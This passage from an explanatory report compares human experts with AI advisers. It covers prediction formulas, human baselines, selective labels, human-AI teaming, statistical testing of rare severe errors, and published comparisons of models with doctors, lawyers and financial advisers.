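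A judge can have a low Rs without being erratic. A doctor who follows a complicated rule perfectly will look inconsistent if a simple weighted sum cannot reproduce it. If her rule is good, C will be high and replacing her with the formula will lose her skill. In the example above, C would have to exceed about 0.5 for her to beat her own formula, ten times the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found. But C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the researchers supplied them. Most advisers have to find their own cues by talking to clients, so laboratory studies probably understate what they add.

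Accuracy also varies widely between tasks. Among the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues list, four weather forecasters' predictions of the next day's maximum temperature had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperature. Three pathologists' ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease had a correlation of almost zero with how long the patients lived. The average correlation was 0.22 in psychology, 0.40 in medicine and 0.50 in business.

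Students did about as well as experts overall. That comparison is weak, because the two groups mostly worked on different tasks and the medical studies included no students.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in a 1954 book whether formulas could predict better than clinicians. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes clinical from mechanical, or statistical, prediction by how each combines information about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the information over informally, sometimes with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. A typical study might give a psychologist and an equation the same patients' test scores and life histories, then check which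 better predicted whether the patients relapsed.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Predictions made by formula were about 10% more accurate on average than those made by human judgement, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistical prediction. Formulas are therefore usually more accurate than human judgement or about as accurate, and when accuracy is similar, the formula is preferable because it costs less to use.

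The formulas can be simple. Kahneman and colleagues describe "reasoned rules", which give equal weight to six to eight obviously relevant variables. A rule for predicting loan defaults, for example, might add the applicant's assets and subtract the debts. In many fields such rules are about as accurate as formulas fitted to past outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of formulas is that they are free of noise.

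These results do not carry over directly to language models, mainly because a formula always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may not. Even with its randomness switched off, a model can change its answer when the style of the question changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models that act as judges of text. The models run locally chose the most probable word at every step, so chance played no part in their verdicts. Adding informal wording made one Llama model change about 12% of its verdicts. The most robust model in the test, one of OpenAI's GPT models, changed about 2%.

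The formulas in Meehl's debate also had a much narrower job than a chatbot does. Researchers chose the variables, and people usually collected and coded the information before the formula combined it. A chatbot has to select the relevant parts of a patient's account itself. Researchers checked each formula against known outcomes for the one question it answered. A general-purpose model answers thousands of questions, and good results on one are weak evidence that it will do well on another.

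A developer could use a language model to extract facts from a patient's account and then enter them into a fixed formula. Meehl's results would apply to the formula, but someone would still have to test the extraction. A language model that makes the whole recommendation may be better than any formula, since it can use details that no formula includes, but only a direct test can show whether it is.

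### Honest mistakes

Some financial advisers recommend whatever pays them best, as clients often fear, but an honest adviser can also give bad advice because she believes in it. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared Canadian advisers' personal investments with those of their clients. The data cover 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*.

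Most advisers invested their own money as they told clients to invest theirs. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive actively managed funds and spread their money too narrowly. Their net returns of −3% a year were similar to their clients'. They continued to hold expensive portfolios after leaving the industry, which suggests that they had not held them only to make their sales pitch convincing.

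*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, did find that conflicts of interest matter, since advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But differences in what advisers believed explained most of the variation in how much they earned from clients. The data come from two firms in one country, so the balance between self-interest and mistaken beliefs may differ elsewhere.

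A client who asked these advisers "What do you do with your own money?" would therefore have learned little about whether their advice was good. An honest answer shows that the adviser is sincere, but a sincere adviser can still be wrong. A noise audit would also have missed much of the problem, because it measures disagreement, and advisers who share a mistaken belief agree with each other. Detecting this kind of bias requires comparing their recommendations with actual returns or with a sound standard of investment practice.

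### How well experts know their limits

Those advisers were confident enough to risk their own savings. Kahneman and colleagues think that experienced professionals are commonly this confident and also overestimate how far their colleagues agree with them. Managers also underestimate disagreement. In a survey for the 2021 book *Noise*, strategy+business reports, 828 senior executives estimated how much expert judgements vary, and their median answer was 10%. The differences in the insurer's audit were four to five times as large.

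According to Kahneman and colleagues, people grow more confident with experience in any job, but their skill grows reliably only when the setting is predictable and feedback is quick and clear. Chess players, drivers and weather forecasters get this kind of feedback. Forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether they were right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and a doctor may never see a patient again, so these advisers could become steadily more confident without becoming more accurate.

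This evidence concerns overconfidence about agreement, not calibration. Testing calibration requires a stated probability for each case, which some lens model studies did collect. In one study listed by Kaufmann and colleagues, nine physicians estimated patients' chances of having significant coronary artery disease, and their estimates correlated at 0.47 with the results of a later scan of the arteries. But a correlation cannot show whether the percentages were right, because adding ten percentage points to every estimate would change the calibration without changing the correlation.

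Asking experts how humble they are is a poor substitute for measuring how reliable they are. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and language models rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether each person needed long-term care. In both groups, the ratings were not significantly related to the decisions, although one would expect people who function less well to get care more often. Experts who rated themselves higher on intellectual humility (roughly, willingness to accept that one may be wrong) did not make more coherent decisions. The models rated themselves higher on intellectual humility than the experts did, but their decisions were no more coherent than the experts'.

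### Why people are harder to test

Testers can run a language model on the same case a hundred times, starting a fresh conversation each time so that it remembers none of the earlier runs. A doctor who sees a case twice may remember her first answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. Her time is also expensive. At the noise audits' pace of two to four cases per half-day, one person would need 125 to 250 half-days to judge 100 cases five times each.

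To deal with the memory problem, the tester can hide a few repeated cases in a long series so that the adviser does not recognise them. The coronary study included 60 replications alongside its 280 patient cases. Each case had five cues, and few physicians would recognise five figures they had seen a hundred cases earlier. More detailed cases are easier to remember, so the tester may need to change the patient's name, reorder the findings and wait several weeks. Another expert should check that the changes make no medical difference. During a long wait, however, the doctor may read a new guideline and change her advice for a good reason.

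One repeat per case is enough to estimate the outcome consistency score used for AI systems. If D is the share of repeated cases in which the adviser was right once and wrong once, then

C = 1 − 2D

C here is the consistency score, not the term in the lens model. A doctor whose two answers differ in this way in 15% of repeated cases scores 0.70. With 60 repeats, the score could easily be off by 0.1. The tester should score the AI system from pairs of runs too, because the Princeton formula gives slightly higher results when there are only a few runs. Adviser A in the earlier example scored 0.79 on five runs per case, but would score 0.73 from pairs.

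Severe errors are the hardest to measure because they are rare. If an adviser makes none in 300 cases, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Testing 300 cases is a modest task with a chatbot, but would take a human adviser at least 75 half-days at the pace of the noise audits. She may also take more care than usual if she knows she is being tested. Testers can avoid this by sending trained people who pose as ordinary clients. Records of her real work cost less, but they omit many outcomes. For instance, a loan officer almost never finds out whether an applicant he refused would have repaid.

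## How to compare the two fairly

Anyone who compares a chatbot with a doctor has to decide which doctor to use, what each adviser may see and consult, and who marks the answers. These choices can reverse the result. A chatbot that beats a tired junior doctor on written cases might lose to a specialist who can examine the patient.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same cases as the AI system. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on measurement theory to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines, then used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between AI and human performance. Claims that a model is "super-human" often rest on such baselines.

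The missing documentation includes basic facts about the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also warns that small samples give noisy baselines. Suppose five doctors average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average doctor runs from about 51% to 89%, so a chatbot that scores 80% could be well above or well below the average doctor.

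### Which human

Researchers choose very different people as their baselines. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, used the average score of qualified biologists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

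If the human baseline is the best attempt by any expert, it gets harder to beat as more experts take part. If each expert solves a task half the time, independently of the others, at least one of two experts will solve it 75% of the time, and at least one of four 94%. A fair test would give the AI system as many attempts as the humans, or use the average for both.

The right baseline depends on what the principal would otherwise do. A hospital considering replacing a telephone advice line should compare the chatbot with the nurses who answer the phone now. A patient with a good specialist should compare it with that specialist. But as the KFF poll found, some people turn to AI because they can't easily see a doctor. Their alternative may be a web search, a relative's opinion or waiting to see what happens. A chatbot could be much worse than a doctor and still help them. It could also do harm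 if it reassures someone who would otherwise go to an emergency department.

### Information, time, tools and incentives

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* also gave its experts the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems it tested, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, had both experts and AI systems answer each question twice, first without background material and then with it, so the researchers could see how much each group gained.

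Equal conditions can still favour one side. A doctor who receives a typed case summary has the same information as the chatbot, but she loses the chance to examine the patient and ask questions. The summary also means the chatbot doesn't have to get the facts from a frightened person. A tester who wants to know why two advisers differ should give them the same information. If the aim is to tell a patient whom to consult, each adviser should be tested as it would work in practice, where the doctor sees the patient and the chatbot receives what the patient types.

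*TasteVal* let its experts use the coding assistant but not AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. *ABC-Bench* banned all AI help, and its researchers checked screenshots and compared the biologists' submissions with AI models' answers. These rules isolate human skill, but they make the experts unlike the doctors most patients now see, since most physicians in the American Medical Association's survey use AI at work, though mainly for paperwork. A test that compares AI with doctors who have no AI help should therefore include doctors with their usual tools as a third group.

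How the human participants are paid also affects the comparison. ABC-Bench gave its biologists up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished, which rewards finishing more directly than it rewards care. In real work, an adviser may fear a lawsuit or stand to earn a commission, and both incentives are hard to reproduce in a test.

### The reference answer

A tester can take the reference answer from an outcome, a rule or an expert panel. Rules often settle tax questions, while medical tests often rely on panels. A panel can favour human advisers who share its training and its mistakes. If a panel of cardiologists wrongly prefers an old treatment, cardiologists who prefer it too will score well, and a chatbot that recommends the better one will lose marks. Outcomes avoid this problem but depend partly on luck, since a patient may recover after bad advice. Some questions,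 especially in public policy, have no reference answer.

Whoever marks the answers should use the same criteria for both advisers and, where possible, not know which adviser gave which answer. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every system compared. It allows more variation in how testers obtain the answers, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform poorly. When a model does the marking, the guide recommends checking its marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

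### Output, decision and outcome

Tests of advisers can measure outputs, decisions or outcomes. The output is the advice, the decision is what the principal does after hearing it, and the outcome is what happens to the patient, client or public as a result. The Princeton study, for example, measured outputs.

Good advice can fail to change what the principal does, or the principal can follow it and still have a bad outcome. A chatbot may correctly tell a man with chest pain to go to hospital, but he may stay at home because the same answer also mentioned indigestion, or he may go and still die. Bad advice can also do no harm because the principal ignores it. A study that measures only the advice therefore cannot show that an adviser helps people. A study of outcomes may need thousands of people to detect an effect, because so many other things influence outcomes.

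A fair comparison has to measure principals' decisions, because their own reports of whether the advice helped can be wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

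Even complete records include only the outcome of the option the principal chose. If a patient follows advice not to have an operation, nobody learns how the operation would have gone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge there decides whether to release them on a signature or require cash bail. If someone released on a signature misses court or commits a crime, the records show it. But if the judge requires bail from someone who would have done neither, nobody can tell that the bail was unnecessary.

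The adviser in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores a person's age and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases. This randomisation lets researchers measure how the advice changed the number of mistakes, even though the total is unknown. The invented figures below show how.

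| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 625 | +25 |
| Released, trouble | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Needless bail | unknown | unknown | −25 |
| All mistakes | unknown | unknown | −30 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, they contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. The judge either releases such a person or imposes needless bail, so if 25 more of them are released, 25 fewer face needless bail.

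The method needs two conditions besides randomisation. The arrested person must not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, because knowing could change his behaviour directly. The advice in one case must also not affect the judge's decision in another, so the researchers used only first arrests.

Across 1,891 such cases, the judge agreed with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often when given the recommendation, but the rate of mistakes did not change significantly.

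### How the formula would have done alone

The formula never decided a case in the trial, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge in cases where the two disagreed. In the 943 cases without advice, they disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail, so the records show which was right. In the other 89, the judge required bail when the formula recommended release, and nobody knows what the person would have done if released without bail.

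The researchers therefore calculated a range for the difference in mistakes. They got one end by assuming the formula was right in as many of the unknown cases as the data allow, and the other by assuming the same of the judge. Information from the cases with advice narrowed the range. The formula would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judge, but the difference in bad releases was generally not significant.

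How much this matters depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes:

Cost of errors = share wrongly released + w × share wrongly given bail

Here w is how bad needless bail is relative to a bad release. For new violent crime, the judge does better than the formula whenever w is at least 0.35, so the comparison becomes uncertain only if a bad release is considered more than about three times as bad as needless bail. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only when w is at least 1.63. The formula is not clearly better than the judge at any value of w between 0.01 and 100. Comparing only the share of correct decisions would implicitly set w to 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

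The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide each case. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. But it received only the information that the formula uses, while the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that weren't in the data. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would have done with the judge's information, and newer models may do better.

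Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the evidence as one judge's track record, and that evidence is too narrow to show how judges in general compare with the formula. The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The method would also work for testing many other advisers. For example, a hospital could randomise which cases come with an AI recommendation while its doctors still make every decision.

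### People and AI together

The judge's experience with the formula is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

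| Human and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Human alone, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

A company that sells an AI adviser could truthfully report that the adviser makes people better at their work, even if they would do better on average by leaving the task to whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. When the law or ethics requires a human decision, comparing the advised person with the person alone matters more, because nobody can choose the AI alone. Comparing the advised person with the better of the two is still useful to a principal who is free to follow the advice every time, since it shows whether her own judgement adds anything.

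In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%.

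This is discouraging for high-stakes advice, because the people who most need an adviser usually know less than it does, and they are the least able to spot its mistakes. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The losses occurred in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a patient does when deciding whether to have surgery. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner, but not by a statistically significant amount. Results varied greatly between experiments, and participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers. Most of the AI systems predate today's chatbots, which can answer follow-up questions.

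An adviser's own accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximise. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that a less accurate model can be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 common cases right and 20 rare ones wrong. A model that is right only on the rare cases could help this doctor more than one that is right only on the common cases, even though it is less accurate overall.

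| | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Accuracy alone | Doctor follows it only on rare cases | Doctor always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser X | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Adviser Y | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Adviser Y is far better for a doctor who can recognise a rare case, but worse than no adviser for a doctor who follows it blindly. Someone choosing by an accuracy test would pick X for both doctors.

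Wolczynski and colleagues also weigh the expert's time against the benefit of advice. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts what the expert already thought, and experts take time to resolve such disagreements. They give the example of having two radiologists read each scan. This improves accuracy, but most US hospitals have not adopted it because of doubts that the benefit justifies the cost.

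### When the advice is misleading

Averages across good and bad advice can hide serious harm. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review 10 past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for the rest. Participants worked without AI help, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

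The three engineers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without help. A fall of 100% means that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies. Misleading predictions led the nurses to get some cases wrong that they handled easily alone.

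If nine predictions in ten raise performance by 60% and the tenth lowers it by 108%, the average is still a gain of 43% (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). A hospital that looked only at the average would probably buy the system without learning that its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in a tenth of cases.

Explanations gave little protection against bad predictions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed the notes even when the highlighted data did not support it. Most participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist a bad prediction better. However, the engineers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will. They recommend testing people and AI together, with separate results for cases where the AI does well, badly and in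 between. They developed this method and are building software for it, so they have an interest in its adoption, but their recommendation still follows from the size of the effect. The same test would work for human advisers. An actor playing a senior consultant could give junior doctors a wrong opinion, and the tester could count how many notice.

### Paired cases and non-inferiority

Cases vary in difficulty, so a tester should give both advisers the same ones. For example, an AI adviser and a group of doctors could each answer the same 400 cases. In this paired design, only the cases that one adviser gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their accuracy.

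| | Doctors right | Doctors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 300 | 36 |
| AI wrong | 24 | 40 |

The AI is right on 84% of cases and the doctors on 81%, a difference of 3 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 6.8. If the tester had given each side a different 400 cases and got the same two percentages, the interval would have been wider, from −2.3 to 8.3.

Neither interval shows that the AI is better, because both include zero. But a hospital may only need to know that the AI is not much worse, especially if it is cheaper or available at night. Medical researchers answer this question with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. If the hospital sets the margin at 2 points, the AI passes when the bottom of the interval is above −2. It passes in the paired test (−0.8) but fails with separate cases (−2.3).

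The hospital must set the margin before it sees the results, or it could choose one that gives the answer it wants. It should also set a separate margin for severe errors, since a loss of 2 points could mean either more unnecessary blood tests or more missed heart attacks.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish non-inferiority. In a test with 20 cases, the difference would often not be significant even if one adviser were clearly worse. A large number of cases also can't make up for a small number of people. Four hundred cases judged by one doctor give a precise estimate of that doctor's accuracy but almost no information about other doctors.

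### How many clean cases rule out a severe error

Severe errors are usually too rare for this kind of comparison. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To rule out a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. If one severe error occurs, the tester needs roughly 4,700 cases in total.

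The test cases must all be different and drawn from the kind of work the adviser will do. Running 300 cases through a chatbot ten times each is not equivalent to running 3,000 different cases, because repetition cannot reveal a fault that none of the 300 would trigger. A person would need at least 750 half-days to judge 3,000 cases at the pace of the noise audits. A hospital could divide the cases among a hundred doctors, but the result would then describe the group and could conceal one dangerous doctor.

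Showing that one adviser makes fewer severe errors than another is harder still. If doctors make such an error in 1 case in 1,000 and an AI adviser in 1 in 2,000, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 47,000 independent cases for each. Few organisations will run a test that large before they start using an adviser. Testers can learn more from fewer cases by choosing ones where a severe error is likely, such as heart attacks with unusual symptoms, but the error rate on those cases will be higher than in ordinary work.

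### Correlated error

An error rate doesn't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 clients each face a 1% risk of harm from bad advice. If each has a different adviser and the errors are independent, about 10 clients will suffer harm, give or take 3. The chance that more than 20 will be harmed is below 1 in 500.

Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same AI adviser, which has a 1% chance of a fault that gives them all the same harmful advice.

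| | Independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Each client's risk | 1% | 1% |
| Average number harmed | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Most likely result | about 10 harmed | nobody harmed |
| Chance that all 1,000 suffer harm | practically zero | 1% |

Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two clients' errors, the standard deviation of the number harmed is

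√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 1,000 clients and a 1% risk, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. Human advisers' errors are also somewhat correlated, because advisers attend the same schools and read the same guidelines. The Canadian financial advisers, for instance, shared a belief in expensive, actively managed funds.

A client whose risk of bad advice is 1% either way has no reason to care whether advisers share a fault or make separate mistakes. The difference matters to those responsible for many clients. A hospital can treat ten patients who took the wrong dose this month, but not a thousand who took it on the same day. However, a developer who finds a shared fault can correct it for everyone at once, which is faster than retraining a thousand separate advisers.

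Correlated error also weakens the 3/n rule, which assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a model errs only after a drug's recommended dose changes. It could pass 3,000 cases the week before the change and then give every patient on that drug the wrong dose. A tester can look for such faults by varying the circumstances as well as the cases, for example by giving the model a new guideline that contradicts the old one and checking whether its advice changes.

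## Comparisons in medicine, law and finance

Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions. Most score a single answer from each adviser, and only a few look at how the advice affects the person who has to act on it. Medicine has the most studies that include real professionals. Finance studies include fewer professionals but examine consistency much more closely.

### Physicians against AMIE

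AMIE is Google's experimental language model for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses and treatments. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, the actor had one text-chat consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

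The study's main weakness is the text chat, which kept the physicians from examining anyone but did not put AMIE at a disadvantage. This version of AMIE also ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

Google has since tested newer versions. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu and colleagues (2025) tested one built on Google's Gemini models in 100 scenarios that ran over several visits. Its management plans were non-inferior to those of 21 primary care physicians, though the patients were again actors who typed their messages.

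In 2026 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, reported a study in which 100 real patients chatted with AMIE in the days before an appointment. A clinician watched each chat and could stop it, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

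A hundred patients are too few to show that AMIE is safe. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority either.

### AI support in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI as a second adviser to its clinicians. Its tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o from May 2024. It checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a possible serious error. The clinician still made every decision.

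*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. In a sample of records reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most errors remained. Penda, which runs the clinics, also had to coach clinicians to act on the tool's warnings, which suggests that clinics would gain less from installing such a tool without coaching.

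The study measured how clinicians used the advice in ordinary work, which few other studies do. But the reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested its own model.

### When the public asks the questions

Patients at home may not know which facts to report, as Penda's clinicians did. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios that doctors had written, then say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024, or whatever they would normally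 consult at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People in the control group, many of whom used a search engine, did at least as well as those with a chatbot.

In the transcripts, many users described only part of the scenario, so the model had fewer facts than when it was tested alone. It still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but about half the time users then didn't pick it out from the other conditions the model had suggested. Two people who described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice, one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

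A developer could not have discovered this from examination scores. The researchers also had another language model play the patient, and these simulated patients did better than the real participants. The trial's main weaknesses are that nobody was ill and that all three models are now old. Newer models may ask more follow-up questions, which would help with the missing facts, but only another trial with people can establish whether users would then recognise the right suggestion.

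### Severe errors and triage

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) measured severe errors using 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated how much each possible action in a case would help or harm the patient. The researchers then tested 31 language models and a group of generalist physicians.

The worst models gave potentially severely harmful advice in about 22% of cases. The best models scored about 10 percentage points higher than the physicians on the study's safety score. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. Omissions are particularly hard for a patient to spot because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The physicians answered from written summaries of cases that another doctor had already worked up, so the result provides little evidence about whom to consult first.

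ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, deals with patients directly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but recommended an appointment within a day or two in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to recommend less urgent care if the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms.

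That last finding shows a failure of robustness, though a doctor might make the same mistake. No doctors took the test, so it can't show whether ChatGPT Health is worse than a nurse on a telephone line. The format may also have lowered the score. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) tested five newer general-purpose models on 17 scenarios. The models chose the right urgency more often when they could answer freely than when they had to pick one of four letters, and they handled ketoacidosis correctly every time. Because this study tested different systems, it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, but it does suggest that the 52% failure rate shouldn't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

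### Lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has published two reports comparing AI products with lawyers. The *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025 covered seven kinds of legal work. The best AI products beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them. The lawyers did clearly better at redlining (marking changes to a contract) and at research in company filings.

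The company's October 2025 report on legal research is closer to a test of advice. Lawyers and four AI products answered about 200 questions of US law. Graders scored each answer on its accuracy, the authorities it cited and whether a client or colleague could use it. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product, was about as accurate as the specialised ones but scored lower for the authorities it cited.

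The report compares AI with lawyers who worked without generative AI, and such lawyers are becoming rarer. The makers of the specialised products chose whether to take part, and those who expected a poor result had a reason to decline. The products date from mid-2025, and their makers have almost certainly changed the underlying models since.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance with 127 law students. They completed six realistic tasks, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview (from September 2024), and some with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools made the students considerably more productive on most tasks and improved the quality of their work.

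Students who used o1-preview produced more invented material than students without AI, while those who used Vincent AI produced about as much. An average grade can stay high despite a few such errors, but a judge may sanction a lawyer for citing a single invented case.

### Professional advisers and models with the same clients

In finance, results depend so much on luck that most researchers compare what advisers recommend without declaring who is right.

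In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared professional advisers' portfolio recommendations with those of language models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 190 professionals and nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients. For each client, they chose one of seven portfolios that differed in risk and return.

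Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, so clients could give up returns for little benefit. The professionals, however, tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, particularly when they recommended riskier portfolios. The models did not do this when the prompt contained no personal information about the adviser.

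The study's 190 advisers give a good picture of how professionals differ, but its ten clients, all wealthy, are much less representative of the cases an adviser might meet. The working paper dates from November 2025, so the models are probably well behind today's.

A second comparison also includes lay people. In an earlier experiment without AI, Matthias Rumpf, Michael Haliassos, Tetyana Kosyakova and Thomas Otter asked professionals and lay people what share of a portfolio various investors should put in risky assets (*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, 2024). Both groups responded to the investors' circumstances broadly as portfolio theory recommends. But their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice, and the professionals' advice depended more on their own risk aversion and income than the lay people's did.

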